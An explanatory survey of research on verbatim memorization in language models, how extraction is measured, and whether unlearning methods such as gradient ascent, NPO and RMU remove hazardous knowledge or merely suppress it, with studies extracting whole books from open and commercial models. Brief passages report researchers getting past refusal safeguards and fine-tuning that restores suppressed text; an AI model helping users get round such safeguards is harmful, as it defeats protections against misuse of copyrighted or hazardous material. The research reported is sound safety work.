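# Verbatim memorization and the removal of hazardous knowledge from language models

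## What memorization, extraction and unlearning mean

Verbatim memorization is a language model's ability to reproduce a long passage of its training text exactly because it trained on that passage. Extraction means getting the model to output the passage, usually by supplying its opening words. In machine unlearning, developers change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned chosen material, such as a copyrighted novel or laboratory knowledge that would help someone build a weapon.

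Memorization became a public issue through the courts in December 2023, when The New York Times sued OpenAI for training on its articles. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab recount that the suit included a 127-page exhibit in which GPT-4 continued articles word for word from their opening sentences. Safety researchers care for a different reason, which is misuse. The main safeguard is to train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around refusals. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argue that a model that has unlearned hazardous knowledge would be safer even when users get around its refusals, since it would lack the knowledge a malicious user wants. That argument depends on the knowledge being gone, which can't be determined from the model's answers alone.

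### How a language model learns text

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It generates text by picking a token, adding it to the end and repeating the process. The simplest way to pick is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token.

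The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. A model is therefore likely to reproduce a long passage exactly only if it is nearly certain of every token. If it gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.9, the whole passage has a probability of about half a percent. At 0.99 per token, the probability is about 60 percent.

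The model makes its predictions using its weights (or parameters), the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that encode everything the model has learned. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which arrange their weights in a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between words, and a feed-forward block (often called an "MLP"), whose units are called neurons. As text passes through the layers, the model computes intermediate numbers called activations, which, unlike the weights, depend on the text.

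Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a measure of error called the loss. For each token of the training text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so it is near zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. The gradient gives, for every weight, the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Training moves all the weights a small step against the gradient, which lowers the loss, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Developers save copies of the model along the way, called checkpoints. No step in training assigns a passage to a particular place in the weights, so researchers have to run experiments to find where a passage is stored.

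### The usual test for memorization

The standard test for whether a passage is extractable comes from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022). The tester splits a passage from the training data into a prefix and a continuation, then gives the model the prefix and has it generate text by greedy decoding. The passage counts as extractable if the model produces the true continuation exactly. In the paper's example, the training text contains "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model completes "My phone number is" with that number, the number is extractable with four words of context.

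In the real experiments the continuation was 50 tokens long, on average about 25 words. Fifty tokens each for the prefix and the continuation is still the common choice, and *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim cases?* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) describes 50 as the shortest output that the field tends to accept as evidence. A second convention is 32 tokens for each, which *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) adopted to keep the computation manageable. According to *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025), most studies use a prefix of 30 to 50 tokens because a very short prefix has many valid continuations and a very long one can make the task trivial.

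A model can fail this test and still have memorized the passage. Carlini and colleagues extracted 33 percent of their test sequences from a 6-billion-parameter model when they gave it 50 tokens of context, and 65 percent when they gave it 450. (These figures are high because they deliberately filled the test set with often-repeated text.) *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) tracked models through training and found that much of the token-by-token learning of a passage happens before the passage passes the 32-token exact-match test. Greedy decoding also gives only a yes or a no, so some researchers compute the probability of the true continuation directly. This separates a passage that should turn up in about 2 attempts from one that needs about 500.

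The more serious flaw is that a model can pass the test without having memorized anything. The Stanford AI Lab post gives an example from a 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, a family of openly released models. Given a fragment of a list of medical abbreviations that broke off just after "SGOT", the model spelled out the term, closed the bracket and went on to the next enzyme in the same format, matching the training text exactly. This could be mistaken for memorization from a single exposure, since the text occurs only once in the training data, but a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on that text produced the same continuation.

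The paper behind the post, *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* by Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), sorts the misleading cases into four kinds. Among the rare sequences that this model seemed to have memorized, 54 percent followed a template whose variable parts were usually in the prompt. Another 21 percent differed from other text only in spacing, punctuation or wording, so an exact search can undercount them. Number series and repetitions made up 17 percent, and the remaining 8 percent combined familiar patterns according to a rule visible in the prompt.

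So memorization is a counterfactual claim. To say that a model memorized a passage is to say that a comparable model, never trained on the passage, would not have produced it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned this into a formula:

memorization of x = (average accuracy on x of models trained with x) − (average accuracy on x of models trained without x)

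"Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models" measured how much better models predict a document when they have trained on it. The study trained 400 small models per dataset, each on a random quarter of the documents, so that some models had seen each document and others had not. One old news text in capital letters scored 0.65. A stock-options notice produced from a template scored 0.04, because models that had not seen it had learned the same words from near-copies elsewhere in the data.

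Nobody can train 400 copies of a large model, so researchers look for substitutes that need less compute. They can use an earlier checkpoint, or continue training two copies of the same checkpoint and add the passage to the data of only one. Carlini and colleagues instead used GPT-2, which was trained on other data. It completed about 6 percent of their test sequences, compared with 40 percent for a model of similar size that had trained on them.

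Researchers disagree about how much the flaw matters in practice. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected passages that a model could complete, deleted them from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40 percent of them. This is weaker evidence against the test than it seems, because many of those passages had near-duplicates or overlapping fragments left in the data, or were simple patterns such as counting. With a stricter filter, the share fell to about 1 percent.

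Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that extraction can be reliable evidence of memorization if it is compared with results on similar text that the model cannot have seen. They tested the open model OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from after. With continuations of only 10 tokens, the model reproduced 7.5 percent of the training passages and 1.8 percent of the unseen ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction was ordinary predictability. At 50 tokens the figures were 0.74 and 0.04 percent, and the single match behind the second figure was text that had in fact been in the training data. An exact match of 50 tokens is therefore good evidence of memorization for ordinary prose, but lists, templates and number series still need the comparison with unseen text.

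The same work separates memorization from extraction more sharply than the usual test does. Information can be stored in a model's weights without ever appearing in its output. In a comparison of books, the model could assign a passage a probability as low as 10⁻²¹, and this would still be clearly higher than any probability it assigned to unseen prose of the same kind. The model has memorized the passage by that standard, but a user would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it.

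### Passages, facts and capabilities

"Knowledge" in a language model can mean at least three things. A memorized passage is one particular string of words. A fact is something the model can reproduce in many wordings and combine with other facts. A capability is a skill, such as solving mathematics problems, that carries over to cases that were not in its training data.

It is harder to define exactly what a model should unlearn when the target is a fact than when it is a passage of text, which has a clear beginning and end, and it is harder still when the target is a skill. *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) gives the example of a model that should lose the fact that Paris is the capital of France. It is unclear whether that model should also stop placing the Eiffel Tower in the French capital. For skills, the paper's example is a model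 trained without permission on another model's worked solutions to mathematics problems. Even if developers made it fail on every problem in that collection, it might still be better at mathematics than if it had never been trained on the solutions.

Hazardous knowledge mostly consists of facts and capabilities. Someone who wants to misuse a model rarely needs it to recite a paragraph verbatim, because a paraphrase would be just as useful. Demonstrating that a method deletes a passage therefore doesn't show that it can delete the knowledge the passage contains.

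### Unlearning, suppression and removal

An unlearning experiment starts with a forget set, which is the material to be unlearned, and a retain set, which is the material on which the model's performance should stay the same. Retraining the model from scratch without the forget set would in principle be a perfect solution, but this costs far too much for a large model. Unlearning methods are attempts to get the same result by adjusting the existing weights.

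The retrained model remains the standard of comparison even when it is too expensive to build at full scale. A never-trained reference model is a comparable model trained without the forget set. Because training involves chance, Yoon and colleagues call unlearning exact when the models it produces follow the same distribution as models retrained without the forget set. Approximate unlearning allows a small difference between the two distributions.

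Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, made the comparison practical by using invented material. They had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors, trained existing models on all of them, and then tried to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. They trained the reference model only on the rest. They then measured the probability each model assigned to wrong answers relative to a paraphrase of the right one, and tested whether these ratios differed statistically between the unlearned model and the reference. With 2 authors to forget, the test still distinguished every unlearned model from the reference. With 10 or 20, the models that came close to the reference had become useless for other purposes.

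Suppression stops a model from giving an answer but leaves the information in its weights, while removal makes the information impossible to recover from the weights, a condition some researchers define using information theory. The two can look the same from a model's answers. A model trained to reply "I don't know" to every question about an author would get none right, which a test that only counts correct answers would treat as perfect unlearning. But the reference model may get some right by guessing or from related knowledge, so the lowest possible score is the wrong target. To tell removal from suppression, researchers rephrase the questions, examine the model's activations, or run a relearning test, in which they train the unlearned model a little further and check whether the knowledge returns faster than it would if it had been removed.

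Whether suppression is enough depends on what access people have to the model. If users can only exchange text with a model on a company's servers, the company may need only for the model to reliably withhold the information. Yoon and colleagues accept that non-disclosure is often a sufficient goal, but they want to reserve the word "unlearning" for matching the retrained model. Suppression may not be enough once the weights are public, because anyone who downloads them can train the model further. Most researchers use "unlearning" loosely to cover both suppression and matching the retrained model, so a claim of success has to be checked against the test used to support it.

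### The methods that recur

Gradient ascent is the oldest and simplest of the few unlearning methods that recur across studies. It runs training backwards on the forget set, changing the weights to raise the loss instead of lowering it. The loss has no upper limit. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) show in *Negative Preference Optimization* that gradient ascent keeps pushing just as hard on examples the model has already forgotten, so the weights drift until the model writes gibberish. They call this catastrophic collapse.

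Gradient difference adds a counterweight. The training procedure minimizes

loss = − (loss on the forget set) + λ × (loss on the retain set)

where λ sets how much the retain set matters. Maini and colleagues used the version with equal weights, and found that methods with a retain set did better than methods without one, though none did well.

Preference-based methods borrow from the technique that developers use to steer chatbots, in which a model trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Negative preference optimization (NPO) keeps only the rejected half and puts the forget set there. If p is the probability that the current model gives to a forget-set answer and p₀ the probability that the original model gave it, the loss for that answer is

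(2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where β is a setting. As p shrinks toward zero, so does the loss, and the push fades out. In theory the slide toward collapse is exponentially slower than with gradient ascent, which NPO turns into as β approaches zero. On TOFU, Zhang and colleagues got reasonable results even when forgetting half of the data.

In *Simplicity Prevails*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that NPO's comparison with the original model biases the unlearning. Their method, SimNPO, drops the comparison and adjusts for the length of the answer instead. They report better results than NPO on several benchmarks. But the comparison also helped keep the unlearned model close to the original. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that models trained with SimNPO often drift far from the original and that their general ability is badly damaged, even with a retain term.

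Li and colleagues designed representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) to target hazardous knowledge. Its loss acts on the model's internal activations rather than its output probabilities. According to *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), one part of the loss pushes the activations at a chosen layer toward a random direction when the model reads forget-set text. The other part penalizes any departure from the original model's activations on retain-set text. On forget-set text, the later layers then receive noise instead of usable activations. Yoon and colleagues class this as obfuscation, which seems fair because the loss doesn't require the information to be removed from the weights.

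### WMDP, a stand-in for hazardous knowledge

A public collection of weapons knowledge would itself be dangerous, so researchers need a safer way to test these methods. Li and colleagues built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) for this purpose. It consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, written by specialists at a cost of more than $200,000. The questions cover knowledge that precedes, is closely related to or is a component of truly hazardous knowledge. At least two experts from different organizations checked each question, and the team removed whatever they judged sensitive. Each question has four options, so random guessing should score about 25 percent.

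The proxy seems to track its target reasonably well in biology. Li and colleagues withheld 122 questions that were too sensitive to publish, and the two models they tested scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. They caution that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into the steps an attack requires. Yoon and colleagues add that WMDP has no forget set in the strict sense and no reference model. A falling score on its own is therefore evidence of suppression.

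### Why researchers test on exact text

Memorized passages are useful for safety research because a researcher can know almost everything about them, though they seem less relevant to safety than biology questions. Each passage has one correct continuation, so there is no dispute over whether a model's answer counts. If the model's training data is public, researchers can also use search tools to count how often the passage occurs in it.

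*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) notes that the Pythia models were all trained on their data in the same fixed order. A researcher can therefore also work out when a passage entered training and pick a checkpoint from just before. The Stanford researchers needed both the count and this date to expose the list of medical abbreviations. Counts miss near-copies, which is how some of the 40 percent in Liu and colleagues' retraining experiment went undetected.

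A researcher usually has neither for a fact about a virus. The fact may appear in hundreds of wordings across papers, textbooks and forum posts, and there may be no checkpoint from before the model was first trained on it.

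## Whole books extracted from language models

The longest memorized texts that researchers have extracted from a language model are entire books. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download for memorization of 200 books. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 could write out *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost word for word. But most of the models had memorized almost nothing of most of the books.

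Researchers previously overlooked the memorization of whole books because they reported averages over many texts, which barely change when a model memorizes a few books completely. They usually draw passages at random from a large body of training text and report the share that a model can complete. By that method, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6 percent of the passages in Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that was part of its training data. But it had memorized effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*.

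### Cutting a book into passages

The researchers divided each book into overlapping 100-token passages, starting a new one every 10 characters. *The Great Gatsby*, which has 270,870 characters, yielded about 27,000 passages. In each passage, the first 50 tokens were the prefix and the last 50 were the continuation. Outsiders usually don't know how a company split its books into pieces for training, so the researchers tried many starting points in the same area to find as much memorized text as they could.

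At this stage, they computed the probability of each passage's exact true continuation without having the model generate any text. They did this by multiplying the probabilities of the continuation's 50 tokens, all of which come from a single pass through the model over the whole passage. The calculation assumes top-k sampling, a common way of generating text in which the model picks each token at random from the k most probable ones (here 40), favoring the likelier ones.

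If each token in a 50-token continuation has a probability of 0.98, the whole continuation has a probability of 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36, and should turn up about once in three attempts. At 0.9 per token, the probability is about 0.005, or once in 200 attempts. At 0.5 per token, it is about 10⁻¹⁵, so the continuation would in practice never turn up. One quotation from *The Great Gatsby* had a probability of 0.352 in Llama 1 30B, which means the model gave each correct token a probability of about 0.98 on average.

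Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1 percent chance of generating it, or one in a thousand attempts. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because it requires an average probability of about 0.87 per token.

### Why guessing can't explain the matches

A good language model that wasn't trained on a particular novel would still predict many of its tokens correctly, such as the second half of a long word. Other tokens, like a character's name or an adjective, are harder to predict, and a few of these are enough to make the product of the token probabilities very small. If the model gives 5 of the 50 correct tokens a probability of only 0.1 each, the probability of the whole continuation can't exceed 10⁻⁵, a hundredth of the threshold, even if the other 45 each have a probability of 1.

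To check this on text the models couldn't have memorized, the researchers ran Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the training data ended. In one of them, Emily Henry's novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, the most likely of roughly 62,000 passages had a probability of around 10⁻¹⁶, excluding the copyright notice and some popular quotations. That is 13 orders of magnitude below the threshold and equivalent to a little under 0.5 per token. Giving the model up to 800 tokens of the real text as a prefix didn't raise any passage above the threshold.

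A second control tested the same book, Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, on a different model. Microsoft's Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, passed the threshold in only four small areas. All four were famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. Phi 4 had very likely memorized these from other sources. So a match is good evidence that the words were somewhere in the training data, but it doesn't show which copy they came from.

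Because the gap between seen and unseen text is so wide, the threshold could probably be lower. The study's figures are therefore best read as lower bounds.

### Which books, and which models

Cooper and colleagues measured how much of a whole book could be extracted, which they call extraction coverage. It is the share of the book's text, counted in characters, that falls inside at least one continuation whose probability is above a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.1 percent, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Harry Potter* was about 96 percent. The table gives coverage at stricter thresholds for three models, with Richard Kadrey's fantasy novel *Sandman Slim* for comparison. All three models were trained on both books.

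| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% probability or more | At 10% or more | At 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
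| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Training on a book doesn't guarantee that a model memorizes it. Llama 3.1 70B memorized more than any other model in the study, but its coverage was below 2 percent for most of the 200 books. The models yielded little of David Henry Hwang's play *M. Butterfly* beyond the copyright notice. The share of heavily memorized books in the study can't be generalized to all books, because the sample wasn't representative. The researchers drew 100 books at random and picked the other 100 themselves, including books by authors who were suing Meta and a mix of popular and obscure titles.

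Larger models usually memorized more, but size explains only part of the variation. Llama 3.1 70B memorized about 49 percent of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, while the similarly sized DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B memorized about 4 and 6 percent. Newer Llama models also tended to memorize more than older ones of the same size, although all trained on Books3. Something in how developers train a model must therefore matter a good deal too.

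Repetition is the most likely reason that models memorize some books more than others. People quote and copy popular books all over the internet, so their sentences appear many times in training data. The seven largest models, from several companies, had all memorized the same two passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, and both contain famous lines with many copies online. Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization*, also found that they could extract more text from more popular books.

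Coverage also depends on the length of the prefix. Llama 3.1 70B covered about 12.5 percent of *Beloved* with a 50-token prefix and nearly 80 percent with an 800-token prefix. Most of the book was in the weights, but the shorter prefix wasn't enough for the model to reproduce it. These measurements don't explain why more context helps. Some stretches of *We Were Eight Years in Power* stayed below the threshold at every prefix length tested. The model may never have memorized them, or it may need some other cue.

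High coverage doesn't show that someone without the book could extract it, because every test gives the model 50 tokens of the real text. A person would need half the book to extract the other half. Cooper and colleagues therefore tried to generate *Harry Potter* continuously from Llama 3.1 70B. They supplied a few words from the opening line and let the model continue from its own output, adding only the chapter headings because the model tended to stop at the end of a chapter. They used beam search, which follows several candidate continuations at once, keeps the most probable and gives the same result every time. The output matched the 304-page book with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the differences were in formatting, with an occasional skipped line. The researchers call this an extreme case, unlike most of the other books they tested. The study offers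 some support to both sides in copyright disputes, since a model might count as a copy of one author's book and contain almost nothing of another's.

### Counting near-verbatim text

An exact-match test does not count a passage as memorized if the model gets even one comma wrong. In a follow-up study, *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) measured how much memorized text such tests miss.

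The main example is the passage in *The Great Gatsby* about Tom and Daisy as careless people, tested on Llama 1 13B. According to Cooper and colleagues' summary of the work, the model's most probable continuation is the true text with an ellipsis at the end instead of a period, at a probability of 0.148. The exact text comes second at 0.143, so the usual greedy test would count the passage as not memorized. A third version, two small edits away from the original, has a probability of 0.067. The three add up to 0.358, so someone who supplied the prefix would get the passage with at most two small edits more than once in three attempts on average, compared with about once in seven for the exact text alone.

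To make this a general measure, the researchers count the tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other. They then add up the probabilities of all continuations within a small number of edits of the true one. There are far too many to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion versions of a 50-token passage differ from it in at most two places. Sampling from the model and counting close matches would work, but a reliable figure for a passage near the 0.1 percent threshold requires about 100,000 samples.

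Their shortcut works because near-copies of memorized text are usually among the most probable continuations. A modified beam search collects those continuations with their exact probabilities, and the researchers add up the probabilities of the ones close enough to the original text. The total is a lower bound on the probability that the model produces a near-copy, and computing it takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples.

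The share of Wikipedia passages that counted as extracted from OLMo 2 32B rose from 1.42 percent to 2.57 percent when near-verbatim matches were included. Individual passages sometimes changed much more, with some going from an exact-match probability of zero to a near-verbatim probability above 0.85. The exact-match probability can be zero because top-k sampling picks only from the 40 most probable tokens. If the model ranks even one token of the true text 41st, such as an unusual punctuation mark, it can never produce the exact text, however probable the other tokens are.

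A developer who checks an unlearned model only for exact matches could conclude that a passage has been removed even though the model still reproduces it with one comma changed.

### Books in models that don't recite them

The models in the 200-book study continue whatever text they receive. Companies give commercial models further training, known as alignment, so that they answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. They often also add filters that block copyrighted text. In January 2026, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues reported in *Extracting books from production language models* that four commercial models from 2025 still produced long near-verbatim passages, in some cases only after the researchers had bypassed the safeguards. The longest blocks from *Harry Potter* were 9,070 words for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 6,658 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 6,337 for Grok 3 and 821 for GPT-4.1.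 Most of the team's experiments recovered 10 percent of a book or less, and the settings differed from model to model, so the figures can't be used to rank the models.

In March 2026, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues reported in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that further training on other text made aligned models reproduce books they had memorized. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 81 books, always keeping the tested book out of the new training text. Even when that text came from a single unrelated novelist, the models reproduced passages from books by other authors. The longest verbatim passage was more than 460 words. A model could not have guessed a passage that long, and the new training text didn't contain it, so the model must have memorized it earlier. Ma and colleagues had also found that further training could undo the safeguards of an aligned Llama 3.1 model.

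The paper is best known for reporting that the models reproduced up to 85 to 90 percent of a book. People involved in copyright lawsuits began asking whether they could cite this number as evidence. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, September 2026) argues that the method behind it is invalid.

The main complaint is that the paper's coverage measure counts any run of five matching words, while the field's usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. A phrase like "two cups on the table" could appear in any novel. The measure also pools matches from 100 outputs for every excerpt, so the models wrote roughly 100 times the length of each book, and every output was another chance to match a common phrase. Cooper points out that 24 of the 243 book-model pairs had coverage of 20 to 51 percent even though no output matched more than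 20 consecutive words of its excerpt.

The prompts may also have revealed some of the text, because they contained detailed summaries of the tested passages. Liu's team discarded matching text that repeated five or more consecutive words of the summary. But a capable model could combine names and phrases scattered through a summary in the same order as the book, and the measure would count the result as memorized.

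Testing the models on books published after their training would show how large both effects are. The 200-book study relied on such a test, but Liu's team didn't run one. As a comparison, the team trained models on synthetic stories and described the result as near-zero extraction, but GPT-4o scored 19.4 percent on *The Handmaid's Tale* in that condition. Cooper objects that a score can't count as almost nothing in the control if the same score counts as a fifth of a book in the main results.

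Cooper's last objection is that the paper doesn't report its costs, which Cooper estimates at more than $11,000 for GPT-4o alone, and that the method produces fragments that nobody could put in order without owning the book. This is a strong argument that readers wouldn't use the method to avoid buying books, but it has no bearing on whether the text is in the weights.

The two sides are closer on that question than the titles of their papers suggest. Cooper accepts that the long passages were genuinely extracted. Cooper also considers it well established that further training can surface memorized text, and helped show this in earlier work that recovered pieces of New York Times articles from ChatGPT.

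A later version of the paper by Liu and colleagues breaks down coverage by match length, which shows how much would count under a stricter standard. When the models were trained on one author and tested on books by others, average coverage was 48.5 percent. About 77 percent of the covered words were in matches of five to nine words, and only 5.6 percent were in matches of 50 words or more. On average, matches of 50 words or more covered under 3 percent of a book, and matches of 20 words or more covered under 6 percent. The share that meets the field's minimum of about 37 words lies between the two. As in the 200-book study, a few books were far above the average. Matches of at least 50 words from GPT-4o covered 69 percent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 44 percent of *The Hunger Games*.

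The later version also estimates how much coverage occurs by chance. When the team scored the models' outputs against unrelated books, coverage averaged 11 percent. This baseline accounts for common phrases but not for leaks from the summaries, because each output was scored against a different book from the one summarized in its prompt. The headline percentages are therefore still a poor estimate of how much of a book a model has memorized, though the long passages are solid evidence of memorization.

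The same paper also compares Llama 3.1 405B before and after alignment, which bears more directly on unlearning. Meta released both versions, so Liu and colleagues could test the same books on each. The base model, which had not been aligned, reached 92 percent on the five-word measure, with passages of up to 2,680 words. The aligned model scored between 10.5 and 24.5 percent. After further training on an unrelated author's novels, the scores rose again to between 49.7 and 80.3 percent. Cooper raises the possibility that part of this recovery comes from the model getting better at literary prose. But the base model had certainly memorized long passages, and if alignment had removed them, training on another author's novels would be unlikely to restore them.

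A model that doesn't recite a text may still have memorized it. Alignment suppressed recitation of the books but left much of their text in the weights, and a longer prefix or unrelated training could draw it out. This inference is safe because the passages are long. Relearning tests on hazardous facts use the same logic but are less certain, since a model might guess a short answer or learn it from the new training text.

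## Test passages inserted into training to study recall

Extracting a book shows that its text is in a model's weights, but it doesn't explain how the model retrieves the words. This matters for unlearning because developers might be able to delete a passage that the model keeps in one place, but if the model partly rebuilds the passage with the same abilities it uses for all text, deleting it could damage those abilities. In 2024, Huang and colleagues studied how models retrieve memorized text by inserting passages they chose into a model's training data.

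### A pair of models that differ in a few passages

In each experiment, the researchers train two copies of a Pythia checkpoint. The control model continues on the original training data. The treatment model continues on the same data in the same order, except that test passages replace the original text at set intervals. If only the treatment model can recite a test passage, it must have memorized the passage during this extra training. The researchers can also vary one factor at a time: how often a passage appears, how good the model already is, or what kind of text the passage contains.

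The researchers collected 100 passages of 256 tokens from material published after 2020, the cutoff for the Pile, the public collection of text used to train Pythia. The passages came from news stories, Wikipedia articles, scientific papers, novels and code in new programming languages. A search of the Pile found no overlap longer than 50 characters. The researchers also made a copy of each passage with its tokens in random order, which kept the vocabulary but removed nearly all the structure.

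To measure recall, the researchers prompted the model with fragments of 8 to 64 tokens from all parts of a passage and recorded the longest run of correct tokens that followed. This length can show partial memorization that the usual yes-or-no test would miss.

### How much repetition a passage needs

The first experiment trained models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on each passage exactly once, then continued training for 200 steps. Each step adjusts the weights to suit a whole batch of examples, so a single passage has less influence in a larger batch. At a batch size of 128, the larger model recalled at best about 12 tokens of an ordinary passage and about 5 of a shuffled one. Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024, smaller steps and longer examples, all of which make memorization harder, so a model would probably recall even less after a single exposure in a real training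 run.

The sequences that the 6.9-billion-parameter model memorized in its original training fit this result. In a sample of them, 94 percent occurred at least once in every 5 million training examples, or about 20 times in the whole dataset. The other 6 percent only looked like one-shot memorization and were mostly templates or slight variants of other text. One was a verse from Psalms with the wording of the King James Bible, but the search had found few copies with the same numbering and punctuation.

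In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters from scratch on 100 or 500 billion tokens, inserting book passages, biographies and test questions up to 256 times. Models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized the same texts more weakly than models trained on 100 billion, so the number of copies mattered relative to the size of the dataset. The 8-billion-parameter models needed fewer copies than the smaller ones. A model given the texts only in the first quarter of training no longer retained them at the end.

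The amount of repetition needed also depends on what counts as memorization. For Wikipedia passages in one of the 8-billion-parameter models, 4 copies measurably lowered the loss, but an exact-match test showed no effect until there were 16. On three sets of test questions, a single exposure raised the models' accuracy. One exposure can therefore teach a model something useful without enabling it to recite the text. This makes Huang and colleagues' result less reassuring about hazardous knowledge, because a user who wants a correct answer doesn't need the original wording.

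Researchers still disagree about whether models memorize some rare passages. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* examined passages that Pythia models could recite even though the training data held at most five exact copies. It estimated how training on other text affects a model's predictions of each passage. For frequently repeated passages, the other text tended to undo what the model had learned, so the model needed repetition to keep them. For the rare passages, the other text had almost no effect on average, which could explain how models retain them from so few copies.

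But a count of exact copies misses near-copies, and other evidence suggests that rare passages aren't a separate kind of memory. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) trained small networks, similar to those used for image recognition, to classify text by the attention patterns it produced in Pythia models. When rarely repeated memorized text was one of four classes, the networks scored only 64.7 out of 100 on the hardest class. That score rose to 89.0 with three classes: text the model could mostly guess from the prompt, other memorized text, and text it hadn't memorized. The three-class scheme still scored much higher after the researchers adjusted for the fact that three classes are easier to tell apart than four.

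### Why better models memorize more

Huang and colleagues next inserted passages after 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 training steps. Models from later checkpoints generally recalled longer stretches of the passages. Larger models also recalled more. A 2.8-billion-parameter model recalled more after 20 exposures than a 160-million-parameter model did after 40.

This is probably because a better model has less to learn from each passage. Training can at most double the probability of a correct next token that starts at 0.5, but a token that starts at 1 in 10,000 needs a several thousandfold increase before the model will reliably produce it. A model that has already learned grammar, common phrases and the usual structure of a news story gives far fewer correct tokens such low probabilities.

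The shuffled passages tested the rival idea that strange text is easier to memorize because its rare combinations of tokens act as unique labels. In most conditions the models recalled less of the shuffled passages than of the originals, though the 2.8-billion-parameter model at 10,000 steps was an exception. The gap narrowed when the passages appeared five times as often. The models still memorized parts of the shuffled text, which they couldn't have worked out from grammar or meaning, so at least some of what a model learns must be specific to the passage.

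Three checkpoints are too few to show that memorization rises steadily through training. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models absorb text most readily 10 to 20 percent of the way through training, and other results that point to later checkpoints. The paper describes predicting which passages a model will memorize as an open problem.

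### Swapping internal states

Huang and colleagues studied how a model recalls a passage by altering its activations while it was reproducing one. A transformer keeps a running set of activations for each token, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Before the model produced the next memorized token, the researchers picked one token of the prompt and one layer, and replaced the activations there with those from the same position and layer when the model read a random text. If the model still produced the memorized token, that token didn't depend on the replaced activations.

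They repeated this for every token of the prompt and every layer. If p is the share of swaps at a given location that leave the memorized token unchanged, the paper defines the token's dependence on the prompt as

d = 1 − (highest p across all locations)

with 1 meaning strong dependence and 0 meaning none.

The formula seems to contain a slip. As written, d would nearly always be 0, because most prompts include some location that doesn't affect the next token, where p would be 1. The researchers also state that the first token of a continuation scores 1 by definition, because the model computes it directly from the last activations of the prompt. That is true only if the formula uses the lowest p, the value for the most influential location. Then, if the most disruptive swap leaves a token unchanged 20 percent of the time, d is 0.8.

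For example, given the start of the first sentence of *Harry Potter*, about Mr. and Mrs. Dursley of Privet Drive, the model continues with "thank you very much". The Stanford AI Lab post reports that the word "thank" depended on the activations for "Dursley" at layer 9, while "much" depended only on "thank" and "very", which the model had just written. Across the passages tested, fewer and fewer tokens depended on the prompt as the continuation went on. Many depended instead on grammatically linked tokens, such as a closing bracket that depended on the opening one.

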